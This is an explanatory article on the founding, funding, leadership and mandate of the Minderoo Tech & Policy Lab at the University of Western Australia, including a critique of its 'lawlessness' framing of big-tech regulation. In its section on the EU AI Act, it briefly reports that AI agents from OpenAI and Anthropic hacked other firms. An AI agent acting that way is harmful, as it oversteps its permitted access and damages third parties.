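# The founding, funding and mandate of the Minderoo Tech &amp; Policy Lab

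## How the lab came to be founded

The Minderoo Tech & Policy Lab was a research centre at the Law School of the University of Western Australia (UWA), in Perth. Its researchers studied the rules that governments set, or failed to set, for digital technology and the companies behind it. UWA announced the lab on 14 August 2020, with A$4.8 million from Minderoo Foundation, the charity of Andrew and Nicola Forrest, whose fortune comes from iron ore. Julia Powles, a legal scholar of privacy and data, directed the lab, and Jacqueline Alderson, a biomechanics researcher, was its tech director. The lab later continued as the UWA Tech & Policy Lab.

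The lab was one of five university programmes that the foundation set up at about the same time. In its announcement, *New tech and policy lab to tackle biggest challenges* (2020), the University of Western Australia (UWA) gave the lab the task of leading a global project, with companion programmes at Cambridge, New York University, the University of California Los Angeles and Oxford. The foundation called the group the Tech Impact Network. Much of what led to this happened in 2019, when the foundation took up artificial intelligence as a cause and hired Powles to lead the work. UWA hired her the same year.

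### The foundation and its new programme

The Forrests started the foundation in 2001 as the Australian Children's Trust, to improve the lives of children, according to Minderoo Foundation's *Our leadership*. In 2013 they became the first Australians to sign the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth. By 2019 the foundation had 85 employees and worked on issues including modern slavery, Indigenous employment, early childhood, cancer and the oceans. The couple co-chaired the foundation when it paid for the lab. In October 2024 they handed the chair to the barrister Allan Myers but stayed on as directors, according to Philanthropy Australia's *Allan Myers AC KC appointed Chair of Minderoo Foundation* (2024).

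Minderoo Foundation's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) lists two sources of support. They are the family's business group, then called Minderoo Group and renamed Tattarang a year later, and dividends from Fortescue Metals Group, the iron ore company that Andrew Forrest founded. The Forrests have also made large single gifts, including A$655 million that Andrew Forrest announced in Singapore on 6 May 2019. *Forrests set Australian donation record… again* (Michael, 2019) described it as the largest gift any Australian philanthropist had made while alive. It beat the couple's 2017 record of A$400 million and took their total to A$1.5 billion. They gave another A$520 million in 2020, which brought the total above A$2 billion, according to Minderoo Foundation's *2020 Annual Report* (2020). The lab's whole grant is less than one per cent of the 2019 gift.

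On the public evidence, that gift was not made for work on technology. In Singapore Forrest spoke of plastic pollution, overfishing, forced labour and cancer, and Michael mentioned no plans for AI in his report of the occasion. Some months later, in the foreword to the 2019 annual report, the Forrests named two new challenges that the foundation had taken up that year: plastic pollution, and artificial intelligence and automation. They wanted AI and automation to serve "the greater good" and do no harm to humanity. They said the A$655 million was a response to the extra capacity that these two causes and the older ones required.

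The foundation called its programme for the second challenge Frontier Technology, and gave it a short chapter in the same report. The chapter's main complaint is that nobody holds data companies and AI developers to account in any meaningful way. It names Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent. The foundation wrote that it had "just two to five years", or until some time between 2021 and 2024, to carry out projects that would define how societies govern AI.

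Under the heading of accountability, the foundation promised new remedies for online tracking, opaque algorithms and the industry's unchecked power. A second heading, "People and Planet", covered the rights of workers and children, the environmental cost of computation and whether companies' clean-technology claims were true. The third, "Red Lines", was the most concrete. There the foundation said that nobody should build machines that lack an off-switch and escape human control, that designers and company directors should not escape liability merely because they act through code, and that companies should not be able to track children, or anyone else, just because someone clicked on a permission box. The chapter does not use the word "lawlessness", which the lab later adopted.

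The foundation also argued that a charity should do this work. It said that many groups had published statements of principle on "ethical AI", but that most of these had no force. It also said that technology companies paid for and promoted a considerable share of the projects on AI ethics and governance, and that many of those projects suffered from industry capture as a result, with companies helping to scrutinise themselves. The foundation concluded that the field needed outsiders, and put itself forward as one with "no vested interests in any specific technology policy or outcome". This is a fair argument against relying on company money, but a weaker one for relying on a foundation's, since any donor can steer research and the foundation offered only its word that it had no such interests.

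The first year's activity was mostly preparation. Staff met AI governance experts on several continents and received research proposals from universities. The foundation also hosted a workshop with an Australian focus, led by Huw Price, a philosopher from Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence. It took place at Forrest Hall, which houses the scholars and fellows of the Forrest Research Foundation, which the Forrests had set up in 2014 with A$130 million. The foundation planned forums of "AI Eminent Thinkers" in Beijing, Perth and Washington for the following financial year. The Beijing forum had taken place by the time the report went to print, since the report includes a photograph of the attendees. Another photograph shows Andrew Forrest with Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, at the World Peace Forum. The published plans did not yet include a laboratory at UWA.

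A second part of the foundation's AI work also involved China. Minderoo Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence*, a later page about its record in the field, first lists its support in 2019 for talks between American and Chinese experts on AI in national security. These were "Track II" talks, meaning that the participants did not represent their governments. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing ran the talks, which began in October 2019, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The Brookings Institution's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* confirms that the money came from Minderoo Foundation and the Berggruen Institute. Brookings also described the two sides as meeting in neutral countries,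 which suggests that the "eminent thinkers" gathering in Beijing was a separate event, though neither organisation addresses the point.

The talks dealt with weapons and governments. The lab grew out of the other strand, on companies and the law, and the foundation needed someone who knew that subject. Powles was the only person the foundation named in the 2019 report as a recruit to Frontier Technology.

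### Julia Powles and her two posts in 2019

Powles came to technology law from the natural sciences. UCLA School of Law's *Julia Powles* lists a science degree from the Australian National University (2004), law degrees from UWA (2006) and Oxford (2009), and a doctorate in law from Cambridge (2015). The earliest publication listed there, from 2006, is about water in cut leaves. She also worked at the *Guardian* as a contributing editor and policy fellow, and at the World Intellectual Property Organization as speechwriter to its director general. By 2017 she had moved from Cambridge to Cornell Tech, Cornell University's technology campus in New York, according to re:publica's *Dr. Julia Powles*, a speaker biography from that year for a Berlin conference on digital society. Her post at New York University followed or overlapped with the one at Cornell Tech.

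She was best known for two investigations of Google affiliates. *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017) examined how the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, came to share patient records with the AI company DeepMind for a project on acute kidney injury. *Urbanism Under Google* (Goodman and Powles, 2019) analysed Sidewalk Labs' plan to build a data-driven district in Toronto and warned of private control over previously public functions.

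Stanford University's Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society, where Powles was a visiting scholar in 2024, described both investigations as successful in its biography of her, Stanford PACS's *Julia Powles*. The outcomes were a little more mixed. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, ruled in *Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust* (2017) that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. The trial had used the personal data of around 1.6 million patients, according to the regulator's press release in WiredGov's *Royal Free* (2017). But the ruling was against the hospital trust, and *The Ethical Digital Surgeon* reports that an audit ordered by the regulator concluded that the two partners had not acted unlawfully. Sidewalk Labs left Toronto in May 2020 after two and a half years of heated public argument. It cited financial uncertainty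 from the pandemic, according to *Can a Smart City Exist as Commons*. Powles's critics could say that neither result was wholly hers. But her years of criticising a very large technology company in print were an obvious qualification to a foundation worried about industry capture.

She returned to Perth in 2019, after 12 years in Europe and the United States, as the Law School's first appointment under a scheme for Vice-Chancellor's appointments called "Be Inspired". The exact date is not public, but the online record for her Toronto article with Goodman, dated 16 May 2019, lists her affiliation as UWA Law School, according to a copy of the entry.

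In the same year she was the first chief executive of Frontier Technology at Minderoo Foundation, responsible for a A$25 million portfolio of projects. The title and the figure come from a biography, the Australian Institute of Company Directors' *Julia Powles*, and such profiles usually rely on information from their subjects. The Minderoo Foundation report for 2019 lists her recruitment as leader of the programme among the year's achievements. The report mostly covers the financial year that ended on 30 June 2019 and describes the planned forums as business for "the coming fiscal year", so she was probably recruited in the first half of 2019, close to her arrival at the university.

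Neither employer mentioned Powles's role at the other. The foundation introduced her as "most recently based at Cornell Tech and New York University". When the university announced the lab in August 2020, it listed her earlier academic posts and her expertise but did not mention that she had led the donor's technology programme the year before. The University of Western Australia's *Julia Powles* also omits the post from its long list of roles, though it includes three others for 2019, among them a state government working group on data sharing. There may be an ordinary explanation, such as a short or part-time engagement. Even so, the university did not tell readers of the launch announcement that the lab's director had recently worked for its funder, which bears on any claim about the lab's independence.

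According to the Australian Institute of Company Directors, Powles founded the network and led it from 2020 to 2023. The University of Oxford's *Minderoo-Oxford Challenge Fund in AI Governance launched* describes her as the network's "architect". So she had led the donor's programme, designed the network it paid for, and directed the centre that the foundation called the "lighthouse" for all its Frontier Technology research. She headed the lab until 2025, when she left to become executive director of UCLA's Institute for Technology, Law and Policy, according to UCLA School of Law's *Julia Powles joins the Institute for Technology, Law and Policy* (2025).

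### From a research group to a lab

The University of Western Australia's *Tackling worldwide challenges in digital technology* (2021), an article from its magazine *Uniview*, gives a different account of the founding, tracing it to the first conversation between two UWA academics, Powles and Alderson. After her arrival, Powles set up a Technology and Public Interest Research Group, which she led in 2019 and 2020. Colleagues in law and in science then insisted that she meet Alderson. In that first conversation, the two discussed how to resist the overtures of the largest technology companies and what to build instead.

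Powles, a law professor, partnered with Alderson, whose field is biomechanics, the study of how bodies move. For more than two decades, Alderson had led research teams in sport and health that used motion capture, wearable sensors and machine learning. She had also built a repository of motion-capture data from sport, which the university described as the first and largest of its kind in the world and as coveted by technology companies. If that is right, the overtures were a practical matter for her, because she held the sort of data companies wanted, about the bodies of identifiable people. She understood how engineers would use it, and Powles knew what the law did and did not cover. Their partnership helps to explain why sport became so prominent in the work of a lab with such a general purpose.

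There is no outside account of the meeting, and the magazine piece is a friendly one, written for the university's own readers a year after the launch. It is compatible with the foundation's account, in which the lab is one of several centres that Frontier Technology created. The conversation with Alderson could explain the lab's mixture of law and biomechanics, but not the funding or the companion programmes on three other campuses in the network's later core (UCLA, New York University and Cambridge). Those came through the programme that Powles had led in 2019.

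On Thursday 13 August 2020, UCLA announced a US$2.9 million award for a Minderoo Initiative on Technology and Power, led by Safiya Umoja Noble and Sarah T. Roberts, and described it as one of several in an international network. MyNewsLA reported the award in *UCLA Receives $2.9 Million for Initiative on Technology and Power* (2020). UWA made its announcement the next day.

The lab's start date is less certain, because the university has given two. According to the magazine article of August 2021, the lab had been at work "since launching in September 2020". The lab's own page, the University of Western Australia's *UWA Tech & Policy Lab*, gives October 2020 as the start of operations. The dates need not conflict, since the lab could have launched in September and started work in October, but neither source gives a day or describes an event. October is the better date for the start of operations,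 because it comes from the lab itself and refers specifically to operations. Some of the work was under way before either month. On the day of the August announcement, the university named the leaders of two outside projects, at the University of Sydney and the Australian National University, and a third project with the Australian Academy of Science.

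## Where the money came from and when it ended

Minderoo Foundation announced A$20 million in first grants to the Tech Impact Network, which it funded through Frontier Technology. The lab's share was A$4.8 million, about a quarter of the total. The foundation planned the network's work for five years, but the lab reports gifts in only two years, 2020 and 2021.

### The A$20 million and who received it

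The A$20 million total comes from *Minderoo Foundation launches $14 million global ‘Tech Impact Network’*, a repost of the news on the South African website Social TV. The foundation's own release is hard to find, and a repost is weak evidence for a sum this large. But the Australian Institute of Company Directors gives the same figure in its biography of Powles, so it is probably right.

Cambridge used its grant to set up the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy inside CRASSH, a research centre for the arts, social sciences and humanities. New York University had the Minderoo Initiative on Technology and Society, and Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the large technology companies, was Minderoo Research Professor there. Oxford received the Minderoo-Oxford Challenge Fund in AI Governance, which the university described as a "stimulus programme" for the rest of the network.

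Social TV gives the network's total as A$20 million, or US$14 million. At that rate, the US$2.9 million for UCLA's Minderoo Initiative on Technology and Power was worth about A$4.1 million. That leaves roughly A$11 million for Cambridge, New York University and Oxford, and there seems to be no public breakdown of it. UWA probably did not keep all of its share, since the lab planned a fund for projects with researchers elsewhere.

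When the University of Western Australia announced the lab, Natalie Skead, dean of the university's law school, called it the headquarters of the global network. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (2022) described itself as the network's first centre. The lab may well have coordinated the other centres, but its grant was only slightly larger than UCLA's.

### The programme in the foundation's accounts

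According to Minderoo Foundation's *2020/21 Financial Report* (2021), the foundation spent A$8.36 million on its Frontier Technology programme in the year to 30 June 2020, just under 9 per cent of the A$95.5 million it spent on all its projects and partnerships. The next year it spent A$8.24 million on the programme, or 7.5 per cent of a total of A$109.6 million. Frontier Technology was a medium-sized programme. In the second year the foundation spent A$19.5 million on fire and flood resilience and A$17.4 million on plastic waste, but only A$2.3 million on Generation One, its programme for Indigenous employment.

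These sums include wages and a share of the foundation's support costs, as well as grants. They total A$16.6 million over the two years, less than the A$20 million the foundation had announced for the network alone. If the foundation paid those grants in full, it must have paid at least A$3.4 million outside those two years, most likely after June 2021. The remainder was probably larger, because Frontier Technology also spent money on staff and other projects.

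The foundation did not list the lab separately in these accounts, but it did list two sums for UWA. In June 2021 it still owed A$14.9 million under a donation agreement with the university, down from A$33.3 million a year earlier. It separately recorded a commitment to UWA of A$11.5 million over the next two years, down from A$18 million over three. All four figures are more than twice the lab's entire gift, and the 2020 figures predate the lab's announcement. The foundation did not state the purpose of either sum, and it had other interests at the university, including a deep-sea research facility, so these figures show the scale of its giving to UWA but not how much it gave the lab.

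### When the money stopped

Oxford wrote in its launch announcement that the network's members would tackle lawlessness in technology "within the next five years", which would have taken the work to about 2025. The Australian Institute of Company Directors instead describes a three-year alliance of the University of Western Australia (UWA), UCLA, New York University and Cambridge, from 2020 to 2023, with the same A$20 million. It leaves out Oxford, which was already missing from the list of sister centres that UWA printed in its magazine in August 2021, though the foundation still thanked Oxford as a collaborator later that year.

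The UWA Tech & Policy Lab describes itself on its *About us* page as the successor to the Minderoo Tech & Policy Lab, which received "independent gift funding" from the Minderoo Foundation in 2020 and 2021. It says that neither the lab nor its researchers have any ongoing affiliation with the foundation.

These accounts can be reconciled. The lab's dates and Powles's would both fit if the university received the gift in two instalments and spent it over three years. The five years applied to the network's programme, and UWA gave no term for the A$4.8 million when it announced the gift. So the foundation may have paid everything it promised the lab and then not renewed the grant. Alternatively, the foundation or the university may have ended the arrangement early.

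Neither of them appears to have given a public reason. Lack of money was not the reason, because the foundation took in A$501 million in donations in the year to June 2021 and ended it with net assets of A$2.6 billion. A change of direction is more plausible, because the foundation was moving from research towards campaigns at about this time. But that cannot be the whole explanation, since the foundation kept supporting the Cambridge centre. The lab's statement that it has no ongoing affiliation is firmer than it needed to be if a grant had simply expired. It might reflect a falling-out, or only a wish to be clear with readers who remembered the old name.

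The change of name is just as hard to date. The university still used "Minderoo Tech & Policy Lab" on 3 August 2021. In its annual report for that year, which covers events up to October, Minderoo Foundation (2021) thanked the "UWA Tech and Policy Lab" but kept the Minderoo name for the Cambridge centre in the same list. The lab may already have changed its name, or the foundation may have written it loosely. Australian Manufacturing, a trade publication, used the tag "UWA Minderoo Tech & Policy Lab" for a story about a national robotics committee that Powles joined in 2022, but journalists often work from old biographies. By 31 August 2023 the university was using the new name in its own announcements. The change therefore came between August 2021 and August 2023, probably nearer the start of that period.

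### How independent the lab was of its donor

The most obvious reason for doubt is that Powles previously headed Frontier Technology. There is no public account of how the foundation chose UWA, whether she took part in the decision or whether other universities could compete. A foundation may reasonably back a researcher it already knows and trusts. But the usual safeguard is for someone else to make the decision and for everyone to disclose the connection, and the university had not disclosed it.

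In its report for 2020, Minderoo Foundation described Frontier Technology's purpose as tackling "lawlessness in the tech ecosystem", almost exactly the lab's own phrase. Powles led the programme before the foundation adopted that language in its annual reports, so she could easily have influenced the foundation's wording, rather than the donor having written the lab's research agenda. If so, the lab was following its director's ideas and not the Forrests', which is reassuring about academic freedom. But it would also mean that she helped to shape the programme that then paid for her work, which raises a concern about the grant.

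The university had its own reasons to keep the foundation happy. In June 2020 the foundation owed the university A$33.3 million, about seven times its gift for the lab. Andrew Forrest had also recently completed a doctorate in marine ecology at UWA. Neither fact is improper, but together they would make it awkward for the university to defend a researcher who embarrassed the donor.

Forrest has also pursued Facebook's owner, now called Meta, over scam advertisements that used his image. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled against Meta over the destruction of evidence in a lawsuit about fake advertisements, according to *JAV teisėjas*, a report by the Lithuanian news site 15min. The report says an Australian magnate brought the case, which is almost certainly Forrest's. He stood to gain, in court or out of it, from tougher rules on what platforms must do about fraudulent advertising,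 which is hard to reconcile with the foundation's claim to have no vested interests. The lab's page also names Facebook among the companies that it says operate beyond effective law.

None of this shows that Forrest asked the lab for anything. His complaint was about fraud that harms many other people, and plenty of researchers with no link to the Forrests have made similar criticisms of Facebook, so the lab could have reached its view of the company independently.

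The money was a gift, however, and a donor who has named a purpose has much less say than the funder of a research contract, who pays for agreed results and can often set conditions on them. UWA, not the foundation, employed Powles. The lab also states that its researchers are free to pursue work "free of external influence". That commitment has some value, but it is a promise rather than a procedure. The lab published it on a page written after the foundation's support had ended, and it does not show what rules applied in 2020. The gift agreement would, but it does not appear to be public.

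There is good evidence that the lab's funding created a conflict of interest, and none that the foundation interfered with its research. But the lab's main subject was not a hard test of its independence, because a donor whose fortune comes from iron ore has little to lose from criticism of Google. Research into how mining companies collect data on their own workers would have been a better test.

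### The foundation turns to campaigning

In the 2020 report that introduced the network, the foundation had already written that Frontier Technology would develop its own advocacy role while the universities did the research. A year later, advocacy took up most of the Frontier Technology chapter.

One campaign in the 2021 report was for a code to protect children's data. Frontier Technology paid for research by Reset Australia, an advocacy group, which found that Facebook let advertisers target children as young as 13 with vaping, gambling, alcohol and extreme weight-loss products. Facebook and Instagram said they had changed their policies. In September 2021 new research found that Facebook was still approving harmful advertisements, and the US senator Ed Markey later cited the work in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg. Frontier Technology also backed California's Silenced No More Act, which the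 governor signed on 8 October 2021. The law limits the use of non-disclosure agreements to silence workers about discrimination and harassment. Ifeoma Ozoma, who had spoken publicly about her treatment at Pinterest, co-sponsored it.

The foundation promised that in the following year it would support shareholder resolutions, which are proposals that investors put to a company's annual meeting. Minderoo Foundation's *Frontier Technology* (2022) reports that it did so, and that it helped a group of small Australian publishers bargain jointly with Google for payment. Its plans included protection for whistleblowers and a new XR30 Knowledge Fund to study the health effects of the "metaverse", the immersive online worlds that technology companies were then promoting. The foundation still described itself as working with a global network of universities, but did not mention the lab.

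This changed how the foundation hoped to influence companies. University research on law can take years to affect anything, while a shareholder resolution or a bill produces a result within months. That helps explain why campaigns looked attractive to a foundation with a timetable of two to five years. Campaigns also raise fewer questions about academic independence, because people don't expect them to be neutral.

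AI later became one of the foundation's "impact missions", its term for urgent causes that its founders value and that cut across its other work. Minderoo Foundation's *Impact Missions* lists it with the missions on plastics and human health and on crisis response, and says the aim is to mitigate AI's harmful impacts. In late 2025 the foundation convened SafeAI, which brings together researchers, civil society groups and politicians to work on Australian policy. According to Minderoo Foundation's *8 things to know about artificial intelligence*, SafeAI commissioned a survey of more than 2,000 Australians. Almost two-thirds thought that AI was moving too fast, and 46 per cent thought that its risks outweighed its benefits. Most preferred clear rules that still allow innovation. When the pollsters removed that option and offered only minimal or strict rules, 69 per cent chose strict ones. Because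 that question forced a choice between two extremes, the preference for a middle course is the better guide to opinion.

In May 2026 SafeAI took its case to Parliament House in Canberra, where the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and two other members of the government joined a meeting with AI experts. The foundation also worked with Tsinghua University to bring together officials, scientists and business leaders from the United States, China and elsewhere, and took part in a United Nations meeting on AI in Geneva.

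The foundation says it has worked on technology and AI policy for "almost a decade", although the programme began in 2019. Its account of that period includes the publishers' alliance and the Cambridge centre but omits the lab, once called the "lighthouse" of the programme.

Cambridge, by contrast, has kept both the foundation's name and its support. On 20 July 2026 the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership (2026) announced that the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy would join forces with it, backed by a new gift of £3 million from the foundation over three years. The partners want to help businesses adapt to an economy shaped by AI, and the institute will contribute its network of business leaders. In 2020 Fiona David, the foundation's research chair, had justified the Tech Impact Network by pointing to "a massive problem of industry capture" in research on AI ethics.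 Working with companies is different from taking their money, and the foundation is still paying, but the centre will now work much more closely with business than David's criticism might have suggested.

### The lab without the foundation

The lab continued with smaller and more ordinary funding. On 31 August 2023 Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade awarded A$494,220 to a consortium led by the lab and IT for Change, an Indian non-profit. This was the largest of six awards in that round, according to the University of Western Australia's *Funding boost to help develop ethical frameworks for tech innovation* (2023). The two-year project, which also involved the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, examined how governments use funding, procurement, registration and regulation to make sure innovators behave ethically. It covered agriculture, health and cities.

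The full award, which the lab had to share, was about a tenth of the foundation's gift. It also came with a defined topic and a deadline, so the lab had less freedom to choose its subject than it would have had with a general gift. But the lab won the money in a government funding round, from a department with no link to the previous job of the lab's director.

The lab now lists government, industry and the university as sources of support. The industry support is notable because complaints about industry capture helped lead to the lab's founding. The lab does not name its industry funders on that page, and "industry" could include a sports body or a farming company as easily as a technology firm.

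Powles has kept honorary research posts at UWA since she moved to UCLA, according to her UWA profile, though in the Graduate School of Education rather than the Law School. In July 2026 the lab's page still described it as a centre of 20 researchers, staff and affiliates led by Powles and Alderson. The page is plainly out of date about Powles and may be out of date about the staff too. The university does not seem to have announced a new director.

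## What the lab was meant to do

The lab's task was to work out how technology companies had escaped the rules that apply to other industries, and to propose better rules. In its August 2020 announcement, the University of Western Australia promised "bold reform proposals" that would serve Australia and its neighbours around the Indian Ocean. It called these countries "tech-importing nations" because they mostly use digital technology that companies elsewhere make and control.

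The lab called the problem lawlessness. On its page, the UWA Tech & Policy Lab defines this as the absence, anywhere in the world, of laws, policies and institutions "to effectively govern the tech ecosystem" and so protect people and communities. Powles used almost the same words at the launch. This is an odd use of the term, since most people would call an industry lawless if it had no laws or routinely broke them, whereas the lab's definition also covers an industry with plenty of laws that don't work.

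### Three themes and their aims

The network's centres shared three themes: tackling lawlessness, empowering workers and reimagining technology. Minderoo Foundation's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) gives an aim for each.

For lawlessness, the aim was to increase the number of jurisdictions with new laws, policies and practices that effectively govern big technology companies and protect human rights. By the lab's definition, that number was zero in 2020, so even one country would have been progress. The foundation set no target and did not explain how it would judge whether the companies were governed effectively.

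The foundation wanted to give expertise and support to existing workers' rights organisations in "hotspot" locations around the world. According to Cashman (2021), in *How the “Future Says_” Initiative is Working to Hold Big Tech Accountable*, the goal was to reduce the dangerous, precarious and invisible work that sustains the technology supply chain. One example was content moderation, in which low-paid workers screen out offensive material before users see it. Sarah T. Roberts, who co-directed the UCLA centre, argued that companies hide these workers to keep users from knowing about the process.

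The aim for reimagining technology was the vaguest. The foundation wanted to put communities and the public interest "back in the driver's seat", and planned to use art and creative communications to change how people pictured the future. Powles similarly called for theatre and poetry, as well as scholars of history, labour and language, in the University of Oxford's announcement of its own programme. Cashman said the idea was that people who can imagine different technology will stop accepting the present kind as the only one possible.

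The university did not explain why its lab would lead on lawlessness, but the likely reason is legal expertise. The lab belonged to a law school and was directed by a lawyer, and two of its first three outside projects were about legal remedies and protections. The foundation also put it in charge of the network's first round of "legal innovation projects". The division of labour did not last long at Minderoo Foundation, which had replaced the three themes with transparency, accountability and rights by the time of its *Annual Report 2021* (2021).

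### The argument for lawlessness

Powles never set out her case as a formal argument in these documents, but her statements at the launch and the lab's page amount to the following:

1. The largest technology companies operate in a "state of exception", free of obligations that other industries have to accept.
2. No jurisdiction has laws, policies and institutions that govern them effectively.
3. People and communities suffer harm as a result.
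4. Therefore governments should end the exception, and technology should serve the public interest.

In legal theory, a state of exception is usually a government's suspension of ordinary law in an emergency. The German jurist Carl Schmitt made the idea famous in the 1920s. Powles applied it to companies. She said "we've permitted" this while the companies made massive profits and stockpiled intimate information about people. The lab's page gives Google, Facebook, Uber and Microsoft/OpenAI as examples.

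The foundation supplied most of the examples of harm. It wrote that companies had used their stores of data to build machine-learning products and sold them as a way to make better decisions, although nobody could predict or explain what the products did. As a result, it said, police arrested the wrong people, governments wrongly penalised welfare recipients, employers refused interviews without giving reasons, and banks turned down loans because of faulty credit data.

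These are serious harms, but they don't quite fit the argument. Police forces, welfare agencies, employers and banks made the decisions, and in 2020 all of them were already subject to many laws. A court can find an arrest unlawful regardless of who wrote the software behind it. The technology companies were involved because they sold products that outsiders could not inspect. Cashman gave the example of a predictive system in New York City's welfare services. Its workings were secret, and according to the campaigner Khadijah Abdurahman, it harmed vulnerable families, including Abdurahman's own. The remedy in cases like this is partly to regulate the seller and partly to enforce the buyer's existing duties, but the lab's slogan covers only regulation of the seller.

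The conclusion also has two parts, ending the exception and building technology for the public, and a country could accept one without the other. A government might use legislation and enforcement to regulate Google very well and still have nothing to replace it with, because building a replacement takes engineers, money and somebody willing to run it.

### Did the law already apply?

Powles also said at the launch that the technology industry "exists in a legal vacuum" compared with other industries and utilities. Taken literally, this was false. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation had applied since May 2018, with fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Commission had fined Google more than €8 billion in three competition cases between 2017 and 2019.

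Australia also had law that could be used against technology companies. The University of Western Australia's *ACCC vs Big Tech* describes how the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) used a general ban on misleading conduct against Google, Apple, Facebook and others. Several of those cases began before the lab opened. Lawyers had mostly used the ban against misleading advertising and deceit in contract negotiations, but its broad wording let the ACCC use it to protect privacy, and the ACCC won a number of times.

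A more basic objection is that technology companies are not exceptional. *Reconceptualising the crimes of Big Tech* (Crofts, 2024) argued that the industry promotes a myth that it is exceptional, and that its critics reinforce the myth when they describe its harms as vast and new. Crofts wrote that many of the harms are routine and that existing law could deal with them. But criminal law developed around individual human offenders and works badly against corporations of every kind. If Crofts is right, talk of a special vacuum around technology could help the companies, because it suggests that no existing law fits them. The remedy would also be wider than the lab's, since better criminal law for corporations would apply to a mining company as much as to Google.

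Crofts and Powles both want to end special treatment, and Crofts cited Powles on the industry's "small liabilities". Crofts found only one of the five largest technology companies, Google, on an American register of corporate prosecutions. Google agreed in 2011 to forfeit US$500 million over improper advertising. Crofts and Powles disagree about whether other large companies are treated much more strictly.

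### What "effectively" would mean

The best reply to these objections is that the lab's definition required only an absence of effective law. Cashman's slightly different version was that many practices are legal only because nobody has written rules against them. Both versions are easier to defend than the claim of a legal vacuum, and the Australian cases support them. In the privacy cases the ACCC won, the company had departed from its own privacy policy. A company that writes a more permissive policy and follows it has much less to fear from that argument, however much data it collects.

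The DeepMind case has a similar lesson, since the British regulator enforced data protection law against the hospital trust and not the AI company. In Australia, the Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Act Review Discussion Paper* (2021) questioned whether the scope and enforcement of the Privacy Act 1988 were still fit for purpose.

Powles's later research moved towards this narrower claim. According to her profile on The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, she researches large technology companies, chiefly Uber and Facebook, and the small liabilities they face even when their misconduct is systemic. She also wrote a chapter on *The Corporate Culpability of Big Tech* (2023). This research assumes that some law applies to the companies, since they face some liability, and examines why that liability is so small. The foundation made the same adjustment in 2021,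 when it complained of a "patchwork" of laws that had let companies write their own rules.

Without a test, though, "effectively" makes the claim too easy to defend, because any new scandal can count as proof that the law has failed. No country has eliminated tax fraud or workplace deaths, yet few people would call accounting or construction lawless. Powles's comparison with other industries suggests a fairer standard: whether regulators control technology companies about as well as they control banks or electricity suppliers. The evidence would have to show that regulators can get companies' internal information, that they act against the largest companies, that penalties exceed what the companies gained, and above all that the companies then change what they do.

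The EU's AI Act is the best recent test of the lab's complaint, and its timetable fits that complaint well. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, but that for a year the European Commission could not investigate those providers, order changes or impose fines.

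Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, and require companies to reduce risks. It can also fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's briefing. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over the most advanced AI.

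The Act's first test came quickly, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other firms. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on the Commission's response in October 2026. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers such cases, because it has an exemption for research, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month.

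At least one jurisdiction now has a law, an institution and serious powers over AI models. It has not yet imposed a penalty under those powers, and there is no evidence yet that a penalty has changed a company's conduct. The AI Act also covers only part of the industry, although the Commission has other tools. In January 2026 it opened an investigation of the social network X under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, after manipulated sexual images from X's AI tool Grok appeared there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

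The lab made a fair complaint about weak enforcement but gave it a misleading name. Its claim is harder to defend now than in 2020, yet the definition on the lab's page is almost the same as the one Powles gave at the launch.

### Why a tech-importing nation

Powles presented Perth's location as an advantage. Western Australia is close to many of the world's net importers of technology, she said, and from there the lab could work both on restraining the technology monopolies and on designing alternatives. She did not explain why the location would help, but an importing country lives with the effects of products it did not design, and its government has fewer domestic technology giants to protect. Rules that work there might also suit its neighbours better than American or EU rules.

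Australia fits the description. In 2019 Australians spent more time on Google's services and Facebook's platforms than on any other apps and websites, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Issues Paper* (2022), which a Senate committee prepared for an inquiry into the largest technology companies.

The difficulty is that a company can threaten to withdraw from a small market. In February 2021, Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week in a dispute over a law to make it pay publishers, and relented after the government agreed to amend the law. The EU, which also imports most of its large digital platforms, has had more success in setting rules for American companies. This lends some support to Powles's view that importers are well placed to write the rules. But the EU has about 450 million people and Australia had about 26 million in 2020, so what works for the EU may not work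 for Australia. Even an excellent law drafted by a lab in Perth could need a larger market to adopt it first.

### What the mandate covered of AI

The mandate included artificial intelligence from the start, mainly its use on people by companies and governments. The foundation's examples of wrongful arrests, welfare penalties and rejected job applications all involve automated decisions. The workers' theme covered automation and the hidden labour behind it, and the lab's early work in sport was about monitoring and surveillance. In their address for 2020, the Forrests also named AI as a threat to democracy. In 2022, after its gifts to the lab had ended, Minderoo Foundation was supporting a project to hold corporations accountable for discriminatory uses of AI.

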